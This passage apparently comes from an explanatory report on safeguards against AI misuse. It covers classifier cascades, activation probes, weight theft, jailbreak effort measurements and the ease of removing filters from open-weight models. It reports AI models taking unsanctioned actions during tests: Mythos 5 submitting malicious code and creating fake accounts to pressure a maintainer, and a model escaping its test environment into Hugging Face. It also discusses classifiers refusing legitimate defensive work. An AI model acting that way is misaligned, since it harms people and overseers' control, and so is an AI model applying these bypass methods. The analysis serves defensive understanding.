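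That is less than half the older rate, but the numbers are small. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer by chance about one time in five.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the large classifier

A two-stage system, or cascade, can tolerate many false alarms from its small classifier, because a flag triggers a closer check by the large classifier instead of a refusal.

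In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

and the cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of that. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, although a more efficient version of the large classifier was by itself responsible for a threefold saving.

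Robustness hardly changed. Attackers in the bounty programme found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and none of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### A probe in place of the cheap classifier

With 77% of the compute going to the cheap classifier, the obvious next step was to replace it. A probe costs almost nothing because it reuses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long list a_t for each token t. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

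z_t = u · a_t + c

Here u is the list of learned weights and c is another learned number. Training a probe this way on labels for whole exchanges would bring back the problem of the harmless opening, so Cunningham and colleagues made two changes.

They first smoothed the scores by averaging each one with the 15 before it:

s_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

A single alarming word can produce a high score at one token, but the average is high only after a run of suspicious tokens. In live use, the probe instead keeps an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

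The other change was to weight the loss towards tokens with high scores:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(s_t)), where w_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens j, so the weights add up to 1. For example, if an answer has smoothed scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three points, the weights are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, and the losses are as follows.

| True label of the whole exchange | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
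|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.06 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the plain average penalises the probe heavily for low early scores, even though the opening may have been innocent, while the weighted loss gives those scores almost no weight. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is almost three times the plain one. The probe can therefore learn to give low scores to harmless openings and high scores only to suspicious text.

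Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It outperformed the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the large one, though it raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

The saving is easy to work out. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

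2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A text classifier needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a small one with 4 billion weights needs

2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations per token

The classifier does about 21,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe. By the same rule, the guarded model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The classifier adds 15% to that, and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

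The probe and the large text classifier also tend to make different mistakes, which makes them more useful together than two text classifiers. In the final system, the probe is the first check and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 is the second. For exchanges that reach the second check, the score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −4 (about 2%), the final score is −0.7, or 33%. The classifier can therefore let through many exchanges that the probe alone would have blocked.

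### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems on compute, robustness and refusals. The compute column shows how much compute each system's safeguards add, as a percentage of what the older system's safeguards added.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
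| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute overhead. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers in the 2025 study.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system's rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, and a second would have raised it slightly above the rates of the previous two systems. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds. But the three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, so the move to exchange classifiers probably improved robustness.

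The final system refuses more often than the two before it, though less often than the older design. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when compared with Anthropic's own later implementation of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Refusals are now rare enough that most users will seldom notice them.

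### Probes for long prompts

Google has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much.

One cause is dilution. Suppose 10 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, and the suspicious passage has all but vanished. The MultiMax probe avoids this by taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt:

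f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is a processed version of the activations at token j, and each v_h is a learned pattern. The probe finds the best match for each pattern and adds the results.

The Gemini cascade accepts the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends everything in between to a language model. One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

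In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) reuse another computation. Many recent models include a small drafting module that guesses the next few tokens, and the main model saves time by checking these guesses together. Zhang and colleagues add a few learned inputs to this module and read a classification from its output. The module has access to the whole text so far, and its earlier results are already in memory, so each extra classification task adds less than 1% overhead.

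In one test, detectors were trained to find personal information hidden in half of a set of 2,048-token documents. A probe that read a single averaged list of activations was right 72% of the time. MultiMax and the drafting module both classified all 100 test documents correctly. On another task, spotting users who contradict the operator's instructions, the drafting module scored 88% to 92% on three Qwen models, about the same as MultiMax.

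Such accuracies would not be good enough for blocking. If a classifier wrongly flagged even 5% of harmless exchanges, a service with 10 million of them a day would block half a million. At that accuracy, a probe is useful mainly for choosing which exchanges to send to a better classifier.

### Thresholds and base rates

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first set limits on how many harmless test conversations could be flagged. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

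Even when a classifier flags very few exchanges, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's final system. If 100 exchanges are truly harmful and the classifier catches them all, 4,900 of the 5,000 exchanges stopped each day are harmless. That means 98% of its flags are mistakes, even though it classifies more than 99.9% of all exchanges correctly.

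In general,

share of stops that are correct = (share of traffic that is harmful × share of harmful traffic caught) / flag rate

With 100 harmful exchanges, this is (0.001% × 100%) / 0.05% = 2%. With 1,000, it would be 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true number of harmful exchanges, and the companies may not either, since to count them all they would have to find the ones their classifiers missed.

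On average, someone who sends 20 messages a day would have an answer wrongly stopped only about once every 100 days. But the mistakes are unevenly spread, so a chemist may encounter them every day while most people never do.

Whether 4,900 wrongful stops are worth 100 correct ones depends on the harm being prevented. It seems easy to defend them if the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because each wrongful stop loses an innocent user one answer, but they would clearly not be justified to prevent rude jokes. At these rates, nearly all accounts closed after a single flag would belong to innocent people, which is a reason not to close them that soon.

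### Who can run a probe and who can run a text classifier

A probe needs the guarded model's activations, which exist only inside the serving process, so only the operator can run one. The same is true of Speculative Probing, which needs the drafting module's stored results. A customer who uses a closed model through an API receives text, but not the activations or stored results these methods need.

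A text classifier can run anywhere that the text passes. A bank could put one on a gateway, a server between its staff and a hosted model, and check every prompt and answer without help from the model's developer. The bank could also switch to another model and keep the classifier. A probe fits one model, often one version of it, and the operator must train a new one after an upgrade. Kavumba and colleagues cite the text classifier's portability as a reason to work with text alone. They reused StreamGuard's training targets for classifiers built on Gemma and Qwen models, and a Gemma version with 1 billion weights missed 3.5% of the unsafe answers in the earlier test.

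Someone who controls the serving process needs little equipment for a basic probe. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that runs a probe during generation and can stop the answer based on the probe's output. In a demonstration with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, training a probe to detect toxic comments took about four minutes on a laptop with a sample of 2,000 comments. The probe scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the layer. That is much too unreliable for blocking weapons instructions, and a probe for that purpose would need far better training data.

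## Why users cannot remove the checks on a closed model, and how the checks still fail

A user of a closed model sends text to a server they don't control and gets text back. That server stores the weights and runs the decoding loop and the classifiers. If the user tells the model to switch off the safety filter, the model might reply that it has done so, but the code that calls the classifier still runs as before.

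A check of this kind stops a harmful answer only if five conditions hold:

1. The weights stay on machines that the operator controls.
2. Every route to an answer passes the check.
3. Users cannot alter the check or the decoding loop.
4. If the check or the code around it breaks down, the service withholds the answer. In other words, it fails closed.
5. The classifier recognises the harm.

The first four conditions concern how the operator has built the service. If they hold, users can't remove the check, however skilled they are. The fifth concerns error rates. When a jailbreak fools a classifier, the classifier still runs, but its score falls below the threshold, so the serving process sends the answer.

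An engineer can permanently fix a route that bypasses the classifier by connecting the classifier to it, but a classifier that has been fooled needs retraining, and the retrained version will make mistakes too.

### Weight theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can load them into another serving process that has no classifiers. The other four conditions then no longer matter for that copy. The thief needs suitable hardware and a description of the model's architecture, but doesn't need the developer's servers or a customer account.

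Weights files don't take long to copy, even though they are large. At one gigabit per second, copying gpt-oss-120b's 60.8 GiB would take about nine minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at the same 4.25 bits each, would take about 70 minutes.

Limiting how fast data can leave a server is therefore a sensible precaution. At one megabit per second, copying out the trillion-weight file would take 49 days. The limit would hardly slow the service, because text takes up little space. A server that writes 100 answers at once, each at 80 tokens a second, sends only about a quarter of a megabit of text per second, before networking overhead.

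Developers have tightened security as their models have become more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in the "Critical" category for cyberattack ability, which means it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's response included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Encryption protects the stored files, but processors normally need the unencrypted weights to run the model, so the operator also has to protect the running machines and the encryption keys.

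Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Preventing misuse of a closed model requires both classifiers and security for the weights. The harder it is to misuse the model through its service, the more an attacker gains by stealing the weights. A developer can retrain a fooled classifier within weeks but has no way to take back stolen weights.

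Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. The copy is usually weaker, but its owner can run it without the original developer's classifiers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists distillation, alongside cybersecurity and research biology, among the uses that Anthropic's newer classifiers are meant to detect. These classifiers therefore serve to protect the developer's control over the model's abilities as well as to block dangerous answers.

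### Every route to an answer

Users can reach large commercial models through many services. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the Claude.ai website, the developer platform, the Claude Code and Claude Cowork applications, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Access through these services can be switched on or off separately. When Anthropic brought the model back after a suspension, it restored access through its own four services on July 1 and promised to restore it on the three outside clouds "as quickly as possible".

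An attacker needs only one route to the model that has no classifier. If six of seven routes have one, the operator could claim 86% coverage, but requests sent through the seventh would not pass through any classifier.

A test of chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how safeguards can differ between routes. Researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT did so one time in ten.

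Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. This is plausible. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two measures that belong to the Claude.ai website, a set of standing instructions on political neutrality and a banner that sends people with questions about voter registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. A program that calls the model directly would not show the banner unless its developer built one.

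But the missing safeguards probably don't explain most of Claude's errors, since the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web interface. A wrong registration deadline is also a different problem from a jailbreak, and neither a banner nor a neutrality instruction is a safety classifier. The case does show that testing a model through one interface can miss safeguards or gaps in another.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns that interfaces without certain safeguard components may introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to fix. An operator can reduce this problem by putting the classifier next to the model, in the serving process that all interfaces share, instead of building it into each website or app.

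### Changing the model but not the check

Customers can change some parts of a closed service, such as by choosing between Azure's filtering modes or writing standing instructions for the model. The third condition still holds as long as the operator decides which settings customers can change.

Fine-tuning is the most far-reaching change that operators offer. A customer uploads examples, such as a law firm's old letters, and the operator trains the model further on them. This training changes the weights, so it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whether or not the customer intended this. AISI names fine-tuning services as another type of access that may create vulnerabilities.

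When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the operator does the training on its own machines and keeps the new weights there. The customer gets access to the changed model, which the same serving process can run. In the simplified listing from the section on the serving process, fine-tuning changes the tokens generated on line 4 but not the calls to the classifier on lines 1 and 7.

Anthropic cited the same separation in June 2026, when it answered a researcher who had shared examples of apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's position is that the strongest protections are classifiers separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them.

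A classifier that keeps running may still become less accurate after fine-tuning. A text classifier still reads the fine-tuned model's answers, but they may look less like the classifier's training data. A probe fits only one version of a model, so the operator may have to retrain it for each fine-tuned version.

The fourth condition can fail without anyone attacking the service. Azure's filter lets unchecked answers through during an outage, and a bug in the code around Anthropic's prototype let up to 128 tokens through after a flag.

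### Getting past a check that is still running

AISI's most recent general figures on the fifth condition are from December 2025. By then, its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced answers that broke the developers' rules and were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

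This is encouraging, but it compares only two systems, and a publicly known weakness worked on the first while the second required a new jailbreak. The figures also measure the time needed to find a jailbreak, and someone who receives a finished one may need only minutes. Seven hours of expert work is a meaningful obstacle for a lone amateur, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer, but a well-funded group could easily manage it.

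The effort needed to get past the checks also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (the people who attack systems to test them), reports that getting past one model's checks took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some classifiers cover only one kind of harm, so the same service can have a strong check on questions about viruses and a weak one on questions about fraud. In a more recent test, the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

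More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance in a public attack competition and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The talk attributes improvements in robustness to companies' investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training.

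That would explain why leading companies still differ so much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a test of four models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. The two that resisted may still be breakable, but the weaker two matter more if attackers can choose which model to use.

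*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 130 for the earlier Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The 11 is a minimum because 0DIN's testing ended early when Anthropic suspended access, but the drop from 91 in one generation is still large. This count and FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 can both be right, because a jailbreak can "work" by unblocking something minor, while FAR.AI was looking for reliable help with serious attacks.

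Developers try to limit the damage from a fooled classifier by adding other safeguards. OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later review of conversations. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so 8.5% get past Astra itself. If a classifier then stopped 90% of those, only 0.85% of all requests would succeed. The actual share would be higher if attacks that fool the model also tend to fool the classifier, which seems likely for at least some of them.

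### Repairing, withdrawing and holding back a model

An operator can keep changing the classifiers after release, and each change can reach every user of a route at once. This control proved both useful and disruptive in Fable 5's first three weeks.

Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

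During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The withdrawal may not have prevented much danger. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All of those it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. After an operator withdraws its model, attackers can still use other companies' models for anything those can do equally well.

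After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating adds up scores on four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others.

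A jailbreak's rating therefore depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same behaviour would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. As freely available models improve, more failures of closed models' classifiers will count as harmless on this scale. This is a reasonable measure of added danger, but it also benefits a developer that rates its own failures.

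Outside testers help developers fix weaknesses before attackers find them. US and UK government teams have produced an effective universal jailbreak that Anthropic is using to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Retesting old attacks is useful because 0DIN's 11 attacks were all known before Fable 5 came out.

Closing accounts helps in a different way, by limiting how often someone can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

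1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%, and the attacker needs about 50 accounts to reach 63% again. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to work than their first, and banning them early is even more valuable. But bans do much less if new accounts are free and anonymous. Bans also require the operator to keep records, which is one reason a developer might insist on storing conversations, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

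An operator can also restrict an account without banning it. For accounts that OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI trained the model to do this, but uses its information about the account to decide when the broader refusals apply.

Finally, the developer can give a model to a few people first, or keep it inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was using a stronger model internally with no plans to release it, and that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

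In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers a separate delay announced in the essay, to the training of the next model.

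By pausing, Anthropic admitted unusually clearly that the fifth condition can fail while the other four hold. It controlled the weights and the serving process, and still judged that its classifiers would miss too much. The pause is also evidence that a company will give up sales for this reason, at least for a while. Any developer can postpone a release, including one that plans to publish its weights. A closed developer can also release a model to a few customers, see what goes wrong and withdraw it.

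### Who can switch the checks off

Ordinary users can't remove the checks, but the operator can do so by changing a setting, and sometimes has good reasons to.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of approved partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak, which Mathrubhumi describes as tiered access for vetted defenders.

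Exempting approved partners from checks gives attackers a new target, because someone who steals a partner's login could reach a less guarded model without copying any weights. The protection then depends on how carefully the operator chooses its partners and how well those partners guard their accounts.

Developers also switch checks off for safety testing, because testers learn little about what a model will attempt if a classifier keeps interrupting it. OpenAI has provided AISI with versions of its models that have some guardrails removed, and has disabled certain safeguards during testing so that the institute could examine the others separately.

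A test in July 2026 showed the risk in this. During an AISI evaluation of its hacking abilities, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. AISI describes the episode as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Anthropic's October 2026 assessment, the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. No jailbreak was involved, because the people in charge had turned off the safeguards themselves, as is normal in such tests.

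AISI also turned off the cyber classifiers when it tested Astra before its release, because they are meant to block the behaviour that the test was measuring (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but this time another language model simulated the whole environment, so the attacks reached no real systems. Simulation is a much safer way to study an unguarded model, although it may miss behaviour that only a real network would bring out.

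### Blocking legitimate work

Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic classifies their work as "high-risk dual use", along with writing exploits and finding bugs for rewards, and Fable 5's classifiers block it. The list of benign uses that the classifiers should allow includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

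Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do damage anyway.

In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that these checks hinder defenders too much. He describes a case from July 2026 in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI had deliberately run without guardrails. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which had guardrails and refused the forensic work. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

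Bianco adds that state-backed attackers who lost their accounts with the leading developers moved to models they run themselves. In Bianco's view, refusals slow down defenders, who mostly use the big commercial services, while determined attackers go elsewhere. Bianco also thinks open models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made closed models' refusals worth tolerating. AISI's measurements only partly support this. GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so the best closed models were still far enough ahead to be worth restricting.

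Anthropic replies that attackers and defenders use the same techniques, and differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. It expects to keep blocking high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". When the newer classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, which can still answer less risky requests. The notice matters to people who rely on the results, and in June Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests.

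The complaint covers two problems that need different solutions. A classifier that blocks someone from reverse-engineering malware is making a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, and better training could reduce such mistakes. But training cannot help a classifier distinguish a hired penetration tester from an attacker if both send the same words. To tell them apart, the operator needs information about the person, which the approved-user programmes provide.

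Vetting users seems right for high-risk work, but it has to happen before an emergency, and small organisations may never get through it. The case for blocking is weakest for tasks that freely available models can already do, because blocked attackers lose almost nothing. Anthropic admits that it blocks a large fraction of these low-risk requests, but argues that a narrower margin would let more dangerous requests through. Whether the margin is worth it depends on how many attacks it stops, and Anthropic has not published that number.

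Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse requests and to keep a fallback model that won't refuse them. For most teams, that means an open-weight model on machines they control.

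## Why the checks do not bind people who run open weights

A security team that keeps an open-weight model on its own machines, as Bianco recommends, is that model's operator. The team decides whether any classifier runs, and so does everyone else who downloads the same weights. The argument has four steps:

1. A safety classifier is a separate program from the language model.
2. The language model's weights produce text without it.
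3. Whoever controls the serving process decides whether to call a classifier and whether to act on its score.
4. With open weights, anyone who has the hardware can control a serving process.

It follows that a classifier binds users of an open-weight model only when somebody else runs the model for them.

People who run open weights don't have to break or bypass any safeguard to avoid a safety classifier. A jailbreak must fool a classifier that is running, and a thief must copy weights that a company is guarding. Someone who runs gpt-oss-120b at home without a classifier does neither, because OpenAI offers the weights for download and doesn't include a classifier with them. Running the model this way takes no extra skill, whereas adding a classifier takes work.

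This claim is uncontroversial. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that external filters are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". The paper's 22 authors include researchers at Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) also says that safeguards outside the model "can be trivially disabled".

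Other safeguards also depend on the developer's servers. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025) lists three kinds that become "largely infeasible" once weights are public: system-level safeguards such as real-time monitors, access safeguards such as vetting users, and maintenance safeguards such as quickly fixing weaknesses. That leaves the weights as the only place for a safeguard among the four described at the start.

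After releasing a model's weights, a developer can take down the download page or publish a better classifier, but it can't delete existing copies or make anyone install the update. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues checked.

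The operator of an open model often has no connection to its developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, by running it on rented cloud processors. CAISI chose the system prompt, length limits and sampling settings itself. It followed the developer's recommendations, but it could have run the same weights with different settings.

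A developer might try to get around step 2 by building the check into the language model, so that the weights would not produce harmful text even when run alone. This is a different kind of safeguard from a separate classifier, and people who have the weights can edit them, as the next section explains.

### Stable Diffusion's separate checker

Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator whose weights became public in August 2022, came with a removable check. One set of weights made the picture, and a separate program, the safety checker, then examined it and was meant to block sexually explicit images. The checker had its own page on Hugging Face, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), where a contributor uploaded its weights on August 22. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the model's documentation, describes running the model with the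 checker as the intended use.

Users did not have to follow that advice. The standard software library for the model included both the checker and a supported way to switch it off. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for an online machine-learning course, tells students that a new release of the library had made this simpler. The post asks them to do so only for experiments and research, never in a product, and warns that they might be breaching the licence they had accepted.

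Some people had good reasons to turn the checker off. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of how often the model produces inappropriate images, rejected the built-in checker because of its high rate of false alarms and used two other classifiers to label the images. The checker also missed a great deal. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore, so operators who left it on could not rely on it to catch disturbing images in general.

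These examples show that a poor classifier is less likely to stay in place on an open model than on a closed one, because people who run their own copy can remove an annoying filter and keep the model. Users of a closed service have to put up with the filter or leave. The examples don't show how many users removed the checker.

With version 2 of Stable Diffusion, later in 2022, Stability AI moved the safeguard into the training data by removing sexual images from it. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the purpose was to prevent images of child abuse. An open model trained on both pictures of children and pornography could combine the two, so the company had to remove one of them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that users accused the company of censorship, and that one group planned a crowdfunding campaign for models without such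 restrictions.

Users also complained that the new version no longer imitated certain artists. Mostaque replied that nobody had removed those artists. Stability AI had replaced the component that links words to pictures, and the new one had learned from data with fewer artists and celebrities. Outsiders can mistake the side effects of a change in training for policy, whereas a separate checker has one identifiable function.

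The change did put the safeguard where users couldn't simply leave it out. But Mostaque replied to the protesters partly by saying they could add the missing content back with further training, which he considered much easier than removing content from a trained model. Some people have used open image models in the way he feared. According to Casper and colleagues, modified versions of these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

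### The same model with and without a filter

The ideal experiment would put the same questions to the same weights twice, once through the developer's service and once on a machine with no filter. The closest published measurements are of political censorship in Chinese models. Although the subject is far from weapons, it is controlled in the same two ways, by training that shapes what the model writes and by a separate program on the server that can stop the output.

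The filter is clearest in DeepSeek's own chat service. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five services 80 sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, five times each (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They recorded the traffic between the server and the browser, so they could distinguish a refusal written by the model from a block imposed by the service. DeepSeek's service, which ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, blocked 35% of the English questions and 38% of the Chinese ones at least once.

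The service blocked 230 of the 1,200 attempts, and about 62% of those blocks came after the model had begun to answer. The question "Who is the leader of China?" passed the input check, but the service regularly cut off the answer, apparently because it named Xi Jinping. The interrupted answers were nearly as long as complete ones, so users' browsers had received almost all of the text before the service replaced it with an error message. Fortune (2025) reported the same behavior in R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which wrote paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghurs before a stock message replaced them.

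Ablove and colleagues note that the openly released versions lack these filters, so someone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 never sees this kind of block. The weights still contain whatever DeepSeek trained into them, which for R1 is a lot.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1 outside DeepSeek's chat service. They counted an answer as censored if the model skipped its usual reasoning and then either refused or recited a standard passage favourable to the Chinese government. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. In a separate collection of 10,030 prompts, chosen because R1 censored them, 97% of the answers were recitations and 3% were refusals.

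The same 10,030 prompts had much less effect on other models. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's Azure, recited or refused in 13% of cases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the prompts, though Naseh and colleagues found its official web version much stricter.

| Model | Where it ran | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's chat service | 80 sensitive questions, in three written forms | Service blocked 35% to 38% at least once in five tries |
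| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft Azure | 10,030 prompts that R1 censors | Model recited or refused in 13% |
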